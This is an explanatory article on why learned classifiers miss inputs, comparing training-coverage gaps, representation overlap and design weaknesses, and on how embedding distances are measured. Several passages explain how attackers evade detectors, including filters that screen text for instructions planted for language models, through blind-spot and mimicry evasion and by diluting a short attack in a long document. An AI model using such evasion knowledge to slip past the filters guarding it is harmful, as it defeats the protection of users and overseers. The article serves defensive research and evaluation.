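# Embedding distance and training coverage as explanations of classifier failures

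## What it means for an input to lie outside the training data

A binary classifier is a program, such as a spam filter or malware scanner, that sorts inputs into two classes. Most such programs now learn their rule from labelled examples instead of having a programmer write it. They often fail on inputs unlike the ones they learned from. One explanation is that the training data left a gap, which more examples would fill. Another is that the classifier's design prevents it from telling the two classes apart, however many examples it learns from. The two explanations call for different repairs, and a developer who wrongly blames the training data may collect more of it to no effect.

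### Scores, thresholds and errors

Suppose a filter reads text before it reaches a language model and flags anything malicious, such as a web page with a hidden instruction to forward the user's passwords. To train the filter, developers collect malicious texts, called training positives, and harmless texts, called training negatives. "Positive" means only that a text belongs to the class the filter should catch. Training adjusts the filter's internal numbers until positives tend to score high and negatives low. The filter then scores each new text and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold.

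The filter can pass a malicious text (a false negative) or flag a harmless one (a false positive). Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Recall, the share of malicious texts that the filter catches, therefore means little on its own, since a filter that flags everything has perfect recall. Researchers instead fix the false-positive rate, the share of harmless texts that the filter may flag, often at 1%. They set the threshold to match and report recall at that threshold. At a 1% rate, a filter that reads 100,000 harmless texts a day flags 1,000 of them.

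A small change in the permitted false-positive rate can change how a classifier is judged. In *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware*, Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues (2017) built a detector for malicious Flash files, a format once common for web animation. Their best version caught more than 80% of the malicious files at a false-positive rate of 1%, and more than 98% at 2%.

AUROC, another common measure, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a score ranks a random positive above a random negative, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. A classifier can have a high AUROC without detecting what it is meant to detect. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, gave a simple classifier the outer parts of web requests, such as addresses and parameter names, but not the contents, where an attack would be. It reached an AUROC of 1.000 because a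 public benchmark had placed every attack in the same kind of request. When the researchers moved the attacks into real browsing traffic, the AUROC fell to 0.496.

### Embeddings and nearness

A classifier works on numbers, so each input must first be converted into a list of them. This list is the embedding, and it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Engineers sometimes choose the entries by hand. The Flash detector, for example, counts frames, images, system calls and other features of a file, and its designers kept 50 of these counts. A neural network computes its own entries. Each layer turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones, and developers can take the embedding from any layer.

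Learning from examples assumes that points close together in this space mostly deserve the same label. Otherwise, a training set would be no guide to inputs outside it. Two phishing messages that differ only in the name of the bank should be close together, and a filter trained on one should catch the other. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, called this the smoothness assumption. They noted that people also expect deep networks to give correct labels even in regions with no training example nearby. For example, a good network recognises a known object photographed from a new angle, even if the image differs pixel by pixel from every training photograph. Distance from the training data is therefore a reason to doubt a label, but it does not by itself predict an error.

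Closeness to the training data does not guarantee a correct answer either. Szegedy and colleagues changed a network's label for images by altering them too slightly for people to notice. Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017), in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, measured how far such alterations shift the embedding in a humanoid robot's object recogniser. They moved every image by the same distance in pixels. Random alterations shifted the embedding by 0.022 on average, while alterations computed to mislead the recogniser shifted it by 2.386, about a hundred times as far. An input can therefore be close to a training example by one measure and far from it by another, so any claim about distance depends on the space and formula used.

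### Natural shift and evasion

Inputs may drift away from the training data without anyone intending it, as when language use changes or a company moves its filter from email to computer code. This is called natural distribution shift, and it can cause either missed detections or false alarms. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of detectors for instructions planted in text, a detector built on the small language model DistilBERT lost much of its recall on code while its false alarms stayed low. A detector that weighs words by their frequency kept its recall on code but flagged too many harmless legal texts.

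Evasion differs from natural shift because someone chooses or alters the input so that the filter passes it. Under natural shift, the miss rate on last year's inputs is some guide to next year's. An attacker needs only one input that gets through, and the average miss rate on ordinary inputs puts no limit on what a search may find. Maiorca and colleagues tested both conditions. They trained three standard classifiers on malware that had first appeared before 2016, and these detected between 66% and 78% of 787 malicious files from 2016. In a simulated attack, 100 changes to a file's counts were enough to get every malicious file past the support vector machine classifiers, even at a generous 5% false-positive rate. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, still caught 40%, but the researchers had computed that attack against a stand-in model and thought a more direct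 attack might do better.

### Two causes of evasion

The simulated attacker could only add material to a Flash file, since removing anything might break the exploit. Each addition raises one of the counts and so moves the file's point in the embedding space. Maiorca and colleagues call the result blind-spot evasion if the point reaches a region where training data of either class are scarce, and mimicry evasion if it lands among the benign files, with the same feature values as theirs.

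They expect retraining to cure blind-spot evasion, because an empty region has no training examples that contradict the new labels. Developers can add the missed samples as training positives, and the classifier can start flagging that region with few new errors elsewhere. When mimicry makes a malicious text produce the same list of numbers as a harmless one, the filter must give both the same score, so new training positives at that point can at best exchange misses for false alarms. The filter can separate the two texts only by using a feature that the list left out.

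The argument has a compact formal version. Let E(f) be the error rate of classifier f on ordinary data, and Eₐ(f) its error rate once the attacker has altered the malicious samples. Write f* for the best possible classifier on ordinary data and f′ for the best possible one on the altered data. The damage from the attack then splits exactly:

Eₐ(f*) − E(f*) = feature vulnerability + learning vulnerability

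Feature vulnerability, Eₐ(f′) − E(f*), is the rise in error that remains even with f′, the best classifier for the altered data. Learning vulnerability, Eₐ(f*) − Eₐ(f′), is the part of the rise that retraining can remove. Suppose an attack raises the error of f* from 2% to 30%, and the best retrained classifier would still err on 12%. Learning vulnerability is then 18 percentage points, and feature vulnerability is 10.

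The experiment only partly supports this. The researchers added 3,000 attack samples to the training set, attacked the retrained classifiers, and found little improvement. They also estimated how much the attack files overlapped with benign ones, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 0 for two distributions that do not overlap and 1 for identical ones. Half the coefficient is an upper bound on the error of the best possible classifier. After 100 changes, that bound had risen by 0.076, and by 0.131 when the attack targeted a retrained classifier, so the attack on the retrained classifier pushed files closer to the benign ones. But the estimate assumes that both groups are Gaussian, with the same spread in every direction and in both groups, so the coefficient depends only on the distance between the two averages relative to that spread. It can therefore show that attack files moved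 towards benign ones as a group, but not that individual files became indistinguishable from them. The new attack may also have found blind spots that remained after retraining.

Retraining worked much better against malware that nobody had tuned to evade the detector. On the files from 2016, retraining on the same synthetic attack samples raised one support vector machine's detection rate from 69.5% to 85.1%. Maiorca and colleagues attribute this to new malware being mostly a variation on old malware, with differences that small artificial changes happen to resemble.

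Recent work on web attacks offers a cleaner case. Kisielewicz and colleagues trained a detector based on ModernBERT, a mid-sized language model, on several families of attack but left out path traversal, in which a request tries to reach files outside the folder a server is meant to expose. Across ten training runs, the detector gave between 37% and 60% of these requests less than a 5% probability of being an attack. When limited to sending at most 5% of benign traffic on for closer examination, it sent on only 50% to 81% of the traversal requests. When the training data included path traversal, it sent on nearly all of the same requests. The term coverage gap refers to this pattern, in which a kind of input is absent or rare in training and most of the misses disappear once examples are added.

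The cause of a failure can also change as an attack grows stronger. Melis and colleagues added a rule to their robot's classifier that rejected any image whose embedding was far from the known classes. The rule helped against small alterations, which, according to them, moved the embedding into a region far from any class. Larger alterations moved it into the region of another class, where the rule could not detect it, and they concluded that any fix would have to include retraining the network that computes the embedding.

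### Where the idea of blind spots came from

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) already contained the idea that a classifier's score is arbitrary where data are absent. Training selects a scoring function that makes few errors on the data. Where the density of data is close to zero, errors add almost nothing to the total, so the score there is "relatively unconstrained". *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of ten years of such research, similarly notes that a classifier can assign these regions to any class without substantially increasing its training loss.

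Biggio and colleagues found that leaving the training data can make an attack fail. Their method altered a malicious sample step by step in whatever direction lowered its score fastest, up to a limit on the total change. Sometimes the sample ended up in a region without training data where the score was flat and still on the malicious side, so the classifier caught it. They therefore added a mimicry term, which rewards closeness to known benign samples. In tests on PDF malware, with the threshold at a 0.5% false-positive rate, the attack could get almost any malicious file past a linear classifier without this term by adding 5 to 10 keywords. It needed the term against neural networks, whose scores were flat over large regions. Where the training data doesn't constrain the score, the score can fall on either side of the threshold, so a classifier will catch some distant samples by luck and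 miss others.

As a defence, the same researchers proposed drawing the boundary tightly around the benign class and treating inputs in regions without training data as suspicious, although this causes more false alarms. *Wild Patterns* adds that retraining on attacks and rejecting unfamiliar inputs both work essentially by countering blind spots, and that neither can help once attack and benign samples share the same features.

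Image researchers have used "blind spot" for two nearly opposite situations. The blind spots of Szegedy and colleagues lie right beside ordinary images, in what they called low-probability "pockets". *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) objects that this account does not explain in detail how the pockets would arise. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019) instead uses the term for regions far from every training example, where training on attack samples gives less protection. About half the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, already fall into such regions, so an input can evidently be far from the training examples without coming from a different source.

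### When the design is at fault

One finding from 2013 sits awkwardly with an explanation purely in terms of missing data. Szegedy and colleagues split a collection of handwritten digits into two disjoint halves and trained networks on each. A fairly large fraction of the altered images that fooled one network also fooled another that had learned from the other half. If the errors came from accidents of which examples got into the training set, a different set should have moved them. (The two halves did come from one source, and could share a systematic gap.)

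Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed classifiers' errors on adversarial examples to their linear design. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If each of n inputs shifts by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the sum, and the weights have average size m, the score rises by εmn. The score therefore moves a thousand times as far with 10,000 inputs as with 10, even though each input changes by the same amount. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a shallow linear model cannot keep its output constant around each training point while giving different points different outputs, whatever examples it is trained on. Deep networks can, at least in principle, and training on adversarial examples cut one network's error on them from 89.4% to 17.9%. The linearity explanation is disputed,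 and *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) cites experiments in which linear classifiers were not always vulnerable.

In general, an architectural weakness is a limit that comes from what a classifier reads, how it combines the parts of an input, or which layer it draws on, and more examples alone do not remove it. Suppose the text filter scores each token (a word or piece of a word) and averages the scores. If 20 tokens of malicious instruction score 5 each and all other tokens score zero, a 40-token message averages 2.5, but a 10,000-token document containing the same instruction averages 0.01. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that small classifiers reading the internal activations of Google's Gemini model did poorly on long inputs after training on short ones. Designs that keep the highest-scoring tokens instead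 of averaging did better. Training on long inputs could achieve similar results at more than ten times the cost, so data could partly make up for a weakness in design. The researchers needed both suitable training data and a suitable design for broad reliability.

The three explanations can overlap in practice, and distance from the training positives alone will not separate them. For example, a malicious text that mimics harmless ones may also lie far from every known attack, but its closeness to the training negatives identifies it as a mimic. The table lists the results to expect when only one explanation applies.

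| Explanation | Where the misses lie | Effect of adding examples | Effect of changing the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | Far from training positives, often far from negatives too | Most misses disappear, with few new false alarms | Not required, though it may help |
| Representation overlap (both classes get nearly the same embedding) | Among training negatives, at any distance from positives | Misses turn into false alarms | Helps only if the new embedding separates the classes |
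| Architectural weakness | No fixed relation; some may lie close to training positives | Little improvement | Misses fall even with the same training data |

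## How distance from the training data is measured and compared

To find out whether a classifier's misses lie far from its training positives, a researcher embeds both and picks a formula for the distance between them. Several choices come before the formula, and few have a settled answer: which model computes the embeddings, which layer to read, how to reduce a long input to one point, whether to rescale the points, and which training examples to measure from.

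### Choosing the embedding

An encoder is a model that turns inputs into embeddings, and a neural classifier can serve as its own encoder. Distances between its embeddings show how the classifier has arranged its inputs. This is also a weakness, because if the classifier gives a new kind of attack nearly the same embedding as an ordinary email, the attack will appear close to the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) raises this objection to feature distances in general. They measure whether an input produces unusual features, but an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one from a different source or kind than the training data, may produce ordinary ones.

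An independent encoder, such as a general-purpose language model, may separate an attack from a harmless email that the classifier places close to it. It may also separate texts by properties that don't affect the classifier's decision, such as language or length. Measuring distance in both embedding spaces takes little extra work. If an attack is far from all training data in the independent encoder's space but among harmless texts in the classifier's space, the classifier has lost the features that distinguish the attack, which points to representation overlap.

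The best layer for measuring distance seems to depend on the purpose. Early layers mostly carry surface properties, while later ones are specialised for the network's output. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) generally got better results from later layers when identifying a classifier's mistakes. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens, 2026) got its best results from an early-to-middle layer when identifying unfamiliar code. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) joined an early and a late layer of an image classifier and detected unfamiliar images slightly better than with the late layer alone (an average AUROC of 0.937 against 0.927), though the difference is about as large as the variation between training runs.

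Encoders for text and code produce one embedding per token, so a pooling rule is needed to reduce these to one embedding for the whole input. Common rules average all the token embeddings or keep only the first or last. Averaging embeddings dilutes a short attack in a long document, just as averaging token scores does. The document's embedding can then lie close to those of the training negatives even if the document contains an exact copy of a known attack.

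### Rescaling the points

Raw embeddings rarely spread evenly in all directions. In Ray's initial experiments, a single direction accounted for 54.9% of the variance. An ordinary distance then mostly reflects differences along that direction, which in text might represent something unhelpful, such as length.

The simplest correction, L2 normalisation, divides each embedding by its own length, so that only its direction matters. Whitening goes further. It subtracts the training mean, rotates the axes to line up with the directions in which the training data vary, and divides each new coordinate by its standard deviation. Afterwards every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. For an embedding h, the whitened version is

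z = (Λ + εI)^(−1/2) Uᵀ (h − μ)

Here μ is the training mean. The covariance matrix Σ, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together, factors into UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are the new axes, and Λ holds the variance along each. The small constant ε (Ievtushenko and colleagues use 0.00001) prevents division by a variance close to zero, and I is the identity matrix. The mean and covariance should come from the training data alone, because otherwise the test inputs would affect what counts as normal.

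Whitening gives every direction equal weight, including directions that contain only noise. Suppose whitened embeddings have 100 coordinates, and an unfamiliar input differs from the training data by three standard deviations in one of them. The difference would stand out on that coordinate alone, but it adds only 9 to the squared distance from the mean. For familiar inputs, that squared distance averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14, if the coordinates are independent and normally distributed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that few dimensions are useful for recognising OOD inputs, and that a model typically can't tell which ones without examples of those inputs. If so, no distance can be best for every kind of unfamiliar input.

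Estimating the covariance is also difficult. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026), a distance that uses the inverse of the covariance matrix detected every out-of-distribution case but was prone to overfitting. With many dimensions, the inverse can be unstable, and the detector may then reject successful runs that merely look different. Two standard remedies are shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance towards a simpler one, and principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions with the most variance. Both reduced the instability but also blurred real distinctions.

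### Choosing the reference set

The reference set is the group of training examples from which a researcher measures distance. Distance from all the training data indicates how unfamiliar a text is overall. Distance from the training positives is more direct evidence of a coverage gap, but it is hard to interpret alone because most harmless texts are also far from every known attack. Researchers can measure the distance from each class separately and compare the two distances.

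Comparing an input's distance to the nearest example in each class can mislead if one class is much larger, because the nearest example tends to be closer when a class has more of them. For points spread evenly through a ten-dimensional region, having a hundred times as many examples shortens the typical distance to the nearest by about 37%. A filter's training set often contains far more harmless texts than attacks, so a new input may look closer to the harmless class only because of this difference in size. Drawing equal numbers of examples from both classes removes the effect.

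Unusual training examples can also make distances misleading. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that extreme training embeddings can lie closer to unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data than to familiar ones, which can make those unfamiliar inputs look familiar. To reduce this problem, Jiang and colleagues drop a chosen fraction of each class before measuring, starting with the examples whose neighbours are farthest away. This is sensible for predicting mistakes but risky in an audit of coverage, because the dropped examples may be the only ones of a rare attack, which would then wrongly appear to be missing from the training data.

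### The formulas

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points a and b:

d(a, b) = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²]

Cosine distance depends only on the angle between them:

d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The dot product a · b is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Two embeddings that point the same way have a cosine distance of 0, and two at right angles have a distance of 1. For embeddings of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so both give the same nearest neighbours.

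Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point x lies from the mean μ, relative to how much the training data vary in that direction:

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

If the coordinates are uncorrelated, Mahalanobis distance divides each coordinate's difference from the mean by its standard deviation before applying the Euclidean formula. Suppose the mean is (0, 0) and the variances are 4 and 0.25, giving standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The point (3, 0) is at a Euclidean distance of 3 from the mean and (0, 2) is at a distance of 2, so (3, 0) seems less familiar. But the Mahalanobis distance of (3, 0) is 3/2 = 1.5, while that of (0, 2) is 2/0.5 = 4, because training examples often lie three units from the mean along the first axis but almost never two units along the second. Apart from the constant ε, Mahalanobis distance is the Euclidean distance from the mean after whitening.

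A single mean describes the training data badly when they form several clusters. Suppose half of the training positives are at (−5, 0) and the other half are at (5, 0). The overall mean is (0, 0), so an input at (0, 0) has a distance of zero from the mean by either formula, even though it is 5 units from the nearest positive. An input at (6, 0) is only 1 unit from the nearest positive but 6 units from the mean, so it would be ranked as less familiar than the input at (0, 0) if distance from the mean were the measure.

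Nearest-neighbour (kNN) distance avoids this problem by averaging the distances to the k closest training examples, n₁ to nₖ:

Dₖ(x) = [d(x, n₁) + … + d(x, nₖ)] / k

Some researchers, including Ray, use the distance to the k-th neighbour instead of the average. A small k makes the result depend on very few examples, any of which may be mislabelled. A large k makes rare kinds of input seem far from the training data, even when a few training examples are close. If a training set contains three examples of some attack, and a new instance lies 0.1 from each of them and 0.9 from everything else, its average distance is 0.1 with k = 1 but 0.66 with k = 10. Whether the training data "cover" that attack therefore depends on k.

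Another remedy is to compute the Mahalanobis distance to each class mean and keep the smallest. This works if the clusters correspond to labels. In a binary filter they may not, since phishing messages and path traversal requests could both be labeled "malicious" while having little else in common.

### Comparing distances to the two classes

Let D⁺ be the distance from an input to the training positives and D⁻ its distance to the training negatives. Their ratio,

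r(x) = D⁺(x) / D⁻(x)

falls below 1 when the input is closer to the positives. Jiang and colleagues use a more general version, the trust score: the distance to the nearest class that the classifier did not predict, divided by the distance to the class that it did. When a binary filter passes an input as harmless, the trust score is the same as r. Suppose the filter passes a text with D⁺ = 0.2 and D⁻ = 0.8. The ratio is 0.25, so the text is four times as close to known attacks as to known harmless texts. If it turns out to be an attack, a lack of similar training positives is a poor explanation for the miss.

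*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which tries to predict when a robot will fail, computes a failure score as the distance to successful runs minus the distance to failed ones. Unlike a ratio, this score depends on the scale of the distances, so making both distances ten times as large also makes the score ten times as large.

Neither the ratio nor the difference of D⁺ and D⁻ can distinguish a coverage gap from representation overlap. An input with D⁺ = D⁻ = 0.9 is far from all the training data, and one with D⁺ = D⁻ = 0.05 is in a region where the classes mix, but both have a ratio of 1 and a difference of 0. To tell them apart, a researcher has to report both distances.

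Jiang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions about the data, the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier for that embedding when the trust score is high, and probably disagrees when it is low. This guarantee doesn't extend to inputs that the best possible classifier would also get wrong. In experiments, the trust score identified correct decisions better than the classifier's own confidence when embeddings had few or moderately many dimensions, but it did less well with high-dimensional embeddings.

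### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong decisions

Researchers use distance for both OOD detection and failure prediction, and often report AUROC for both. A score for OOD detection should rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones, whatever the classifier decides about them, while a score for failure prediction should rank wrong decisions above right ones, wherever the inputs come from. Success at OOD detection is often taken as evidence that distance explains errors, but the same score can do poorly at failure prediction.

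A distance can detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs perfectly and still predict errors imperfectly. For example, a classifier might make 10 errors on 100 familiar inputs and 40 errors on 100 unfamiliar ones. If a distance ranks every unfamiliar input above every familiar one but orders inputs within each group at random, its AUROC for OOD detection is 1. Its AUROC for errors is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct decision. With a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, the error is unfamiliar and the correct decision familiar, and the distance ranks the pair correctly. With a probability of 0.44, both come from the same group, and the distance ranks the pair correctly half the time. The AUROC for errors is therefore 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70, even though the classifier makes four times as many errors on unfamiliar inputs. If both groups had the same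 error rate, it would be 0.5.

In Ievtushenko and colleagues' best setting, distance separated unfamiliar from familiar code with an average AUROC of 0.739. It ranked a classifier's own errors with an AUROC of only 0.593, and those of a separate, larger model with an AUROC of 0.556.

A change in training can move the two measures in opposite directions. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained one image classifier in the standard way and another with CutMix, which pastes patches of training images into one another. The CutMix classifier was better at distinguishing handwritten digits from the kind of photographs it had learned from, but worse at giving low confidence to its mistakes on those photographs. Both scores came from the classifiers' outputs, not from embedding distances. Li and colleagues recommend using a separate score for each task and accepting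 a decision only if it passes both thresholds. In their tests, adding an OOD score to ordinary confidence helped when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but helped little when they were similar. They also cite two earlier comparisons in which better OOD detection did not reliably lead to better failure prediction.

The clearest failure comes from chemistry. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, studied a model that identifies a molecule from its mass spectrum by ranking up to 256 candidates. They wanted a score that would show which answers to reject. To compare scores, they accepted predictions in order of trustworthiness, recorded the error rate among those accepted so far, and computed the area under the resulting curve (AURC). They then put each score on a scale from perfect to random:

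relative AURC = (AURC − AURC of perfect ranking) / (AURC of random ranking − AURC of perfect ranking)

A perfect measure scores 0 and a random one scores about 1. Depending on how many of the top-ranked candidates counted as an answer, kNN distance scored between 0.915 and 0.985, and Mahalanobis distance between 0.893 and 0.977. The model's own confidence scored between 0.366 and 0.498. Trying several values of k and reducing the number of dimensions with PCA lowered the best distance score only to 0.886, compared with 0.30 for confidence.

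Jürgens and colleagues point out that the network learned its embedding to predict molecular structure, so hard cases need not lie far from the training data. Whether the model finds the right molecule also depends on how many similar candidates there are. The number of candidates, which does not depend on the training data, predicted errors much better than distance did, with scores from 0.390 to 0.548. The benchmark's design may also have made distance less useful for predicting errors. It keeps every test molecule structurally different from every training molecule, so all the test inputs were somewhat unfamiliar and their distances may have varied less.

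### When changing the formula does not help

In *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, Rashidi (2026) tested whether changing the formula improves a distance that performs badly. The task was to flag anomalous frames in surveillance video, such as those showing a bicycle on a footpath. The farther a frame was from the normal training frames, the more suspicious it was considered. Rashidi used four datasets filmed in different places and four general-purpose image encoders, none adapted to the task, and measured each frame's average cosine distance to its five nearest training frames.

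The average AUROC was 0.704 when the training and test frames came from the same dataset, but 0.499, no better than guessing, when they came from different datasets. The worst combination had an AUROC of 0.340, which means that normal frames in the new scene usually looked more anomalous than the actual anomalies. DINOv2 had the best average of any encoder within datasets (0.725) and the worst across them (0.490).

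Rashidi then replaced kNN distance with Mahalanobis distance on three of the datasets. The results barely changed:

| Distance | Same dataset | Different dataset | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | 0.707 | 0.505 | 0.202 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.704 | 0.497 | 0.208 |

One of these formulas compares a frame with its nearest neighbours and the other compares it with a single mean, so their agreement makes it unlikely that either formula caused the problem. Rashidi concludes that the problem comes from the features, which mostly encode what a particular scene looks like. That is plausible, but the control does not rule out some other explanations. Rashidi tried only one value of k, and both formulas used a single embedding for the whole frame, which a bicycle may affect much less than the background does.

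The reference set also affects the result. With the encoders unchanged, the features gave an AUROC of about 0.70 once the reference frames came from the new camera. Much of the collapse therefore behaves like a coverage gap, which normal footage from that camera should close. Without such footage, the features cannot be used to transfer a notion of "anomalous" from one scene to another.

The detector would still be unusable if the gap were closed. With the threshold set to catch 90% of anomalous frames, it raised a median of 26,406 false alarms an hour within a single dataset, from a camera that records 36,000 frames an hour.

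### How training and class structure change Mahalanobis scores

The way a classifier learns its embedding affects the distances measured in it. CenterLoss, a common addition to training, penalises embeddings that lie far from the average of their class, which pulls each class into a tighter cluster. Ray tested its effect on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, using house numbers, objects from other categories and random noise as the unfamiliar images. With CenterLoss, accuracy was slightly higher (93.4% against 93.1%), but the average AUROC for out-of-distribution detection was lower (0.9366 against 0.9483). Ray suggests that tightening the clusters leaves less room between them for unfamiliar images to stand out and makes the covariance harder to estimate.

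The evidence for this is weak because it compares only one training run of each version. Over five runs with CenterLoss, the average AUROC ranged from 0.921 to 0.945, a spread twice as large as the claimed effect, and Ray did not repeat the version without CenterLoss. A small network computes the final score from Mahalanobis distance and two other measures, so the score doesn't measure distance alone. That network was trained on random noise and real house-number photographs, though not the photographs used in the test.

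Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, take advantage of clustering that is already present. Late in training, networks tend towards a state called neural collapse: the embeddings of each class gather around their mean, and the means end up at equal distances from one another. A familiar image should then be close to one class mean and far from all the others, so its distances to the various classes vary a great deal. An unfamiliar image tends to be fairly far from all of them, and its distances vary less. Kim and Yoon add this variance to the usual score:

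S(x) = −(smallest d_c) + α × (variance of d_c across classes)

Here d_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of class c, and a higher S means a more familiar input. The weight α controls how much the variance counts. The table gives AUROC for OOD detection on three image collections with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes. The values are averaged over several kinds of unfamiliar image and, for ImageNet, also over three network designs.

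| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN distance | 0.9181 | 0.7835 | 0.8336 |
| Mahalanobis, raw embeddings | 0.8812 | 0.6685 | 0.8024 |
| Mahalanobis, embeddings of length 1 | 0.9080 | 0.8275 | 0.8775 |
| The same with the variance term (MahaVar) | 0.9112 | 0.8380 | 0.8864 |

Dividing each embedding by its length improved the ImageNet result by 0.075, while the variance term added only 0.009. The choice of formula mattered about as little. With normalised embeddings and the variance term, replacing Mahalanobis with Euclidean distance to the class means lowered the AUROC from 0.886 to 0.880. Neither kNN nor Mahalanobis distance is consistently better. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, kNN beats Mahalanobis on raw embeddings but loses to it on normalised ones, and on CIFAR-10 kNN beats both versions of Mahalanobis. In Ray's comparison of standard methods, kNN reached 0.897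 and Mahalanobis 0.679. Some of that gap may come from normalisation rather than the formulas, because the kNN version used cosine distance, which ignores length, and the Mahalanobis version apparently used raw embeddings.

MahaVar is probably less useful for a binary filter. With only two classes, the variance of the class distances equals (d₊ − d₋)²/4, so it depends only on the difference between the two distances. Kim and Yoon tested classifiers with at least ten classes. Even there, the gain on ImageNet fell from about 0.012 to 0.003 for a network whose embedding had fewer dimensions than there were classes, too few for all the class means to be equally far apart. They also chose α using images known to be unfamiliar, and a developer worried about unknown attacks may not have such examples.

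### Reporting a distance

No two of these studies measured distance in the same way, so their figures can't be compared directly.

| Study | Embedding | Rescaling | Reference set | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rashidi | Four general-purpose image encoders | Length 1 | Normal frames | Cosine to the 5 nearest; Mahalanobis |
| Jürgens and colleagues | Last hidden layer of the model | Length 1, sometimes PCA | All training spectra | Euclidean to the 100 nearest; Mahalanobis |
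| Kim and Yoon | Last hidden layer of the classifier | Length 1 | Mean of each class | Mahalanobis, plus variance across classes |
| Ray | An early and a late layer, joined | Length 1 | Mean of each class | Mahalanobis, combined with two other measures |
| Ievtushenko and colleagues | Early-to-middle layer of a code model | Whitening | All training functions | Cosine to the nearest |

Theory narrows these choices only a little. A single mean is a poor summary of data that form several clusters, and raw embeddings need some correction if one direction dominates. Researchers still choose the layer, the pooling rule, the value of k and the size of the reference set largely by trial and error. A researcher who tries eight values of k on thirteen layers has 104 settings to pick from, and the best will look good partly by luck. Researchers should therefore choose the setting on separate validation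 data and report the range of results across settings as well as the best one. Repeating the measurement with a second encoder shows whether a finding depends on the first.

The most informative figure for a claim about errors is the AUROC for using distance to rank wrong decisions above right ones, reported beside the same figure for the classifier's own confidence. A filter's misses and false alarms need separate figures, since distance from the positives may be related to one and not the other. Raw distances are hard to interpret because 0.4 may be large in one embedding and small in another. It is clearer to report where an input falls among held-out examples from the training source, for instance that a missed attack is farther from the training positives than 99% of held-out attacks.

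## Whether errors increase with distance

A classifier that gives similar scores to nearby inputs should catch attacks close to its training positives and make more errors on attacks farther away. A short proof shows that it catches the close attacks, given a limit on how fast the score can change. Whether errors become more common with distance has to be tested empirically, and the evidence is mixed.

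### A guaranteed radius around each training positive

Suppose that moving an input by a distance d in the embedding space changes the classifier's score s by at most L × d. The smallest L for which this holds is the classifier's Lipschitz constant. Let a training positive p score m above the threshold t. Then for any input x,

s(x) ≥ s(p) − L × d(x, p) = t + m − L × d(x, p)

The right-hand side is above t whenever d(x, p) is less than m/L, so the classifier flags every input within that radius of p. If p scores 0.9, the threshold is 0.5 and L is 2, then m is 0.4 and the radius is 0.2. An input at a distance of 0.1 must score at least 0.7, while one at 0.3 could score as low as 0.3.

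Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) use the same reasoning in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with a known L, to certify that small alterations cannot change a prediction. They stress that such a certificate shows a prediction to be stable, not correct. For example, the classifier is certain to flag any harmless text within 0.2 of p, which is a false alarm. Likewise, if a training negative scores 0.2, the classifier passes every text within 0.15 of it, including any attack.

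*Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) applies the argument to a set of labelled points in an embedding space. Each point gives a lower bound on the score of a new input, and the highest bound is the one that applies, even if it doesn't come from the nearest point. With L = 2 and a threshold of 0.5, suppose an input lies 0.1 from a positive that scores 0.6 and 0.15 from another that scores 0.9. The nearer positive guarantees a score of at least 0.4, but the other guarantees at least 0.6, so the classifier flags the input. Nearest-neighbour distance does not reflect this difference in margins.

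By the same argument, if every labelled point has a margin of at least γ, each is the centre of a ball of radius at least γ/L, and the covered region can be defined as the union of these balls. Khosravani uses this definition to decide which inputs to label on a limited budget. Always choosing the input whose ball adds the most new coverage achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best coverage possible within that budget.

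### What the argument leaves open

Beyond the radius, a miss is possible but not inevitable. A linear classifier's score rises steadily in one direction and falls in the opposite one, so an attack far from p in the first direction scores even higher than p. Some of Biggio and colleagues' attacks on PDF filters failed for a similar reason. The proof limits where misses can occur, but it gives no miss rate for any distance.

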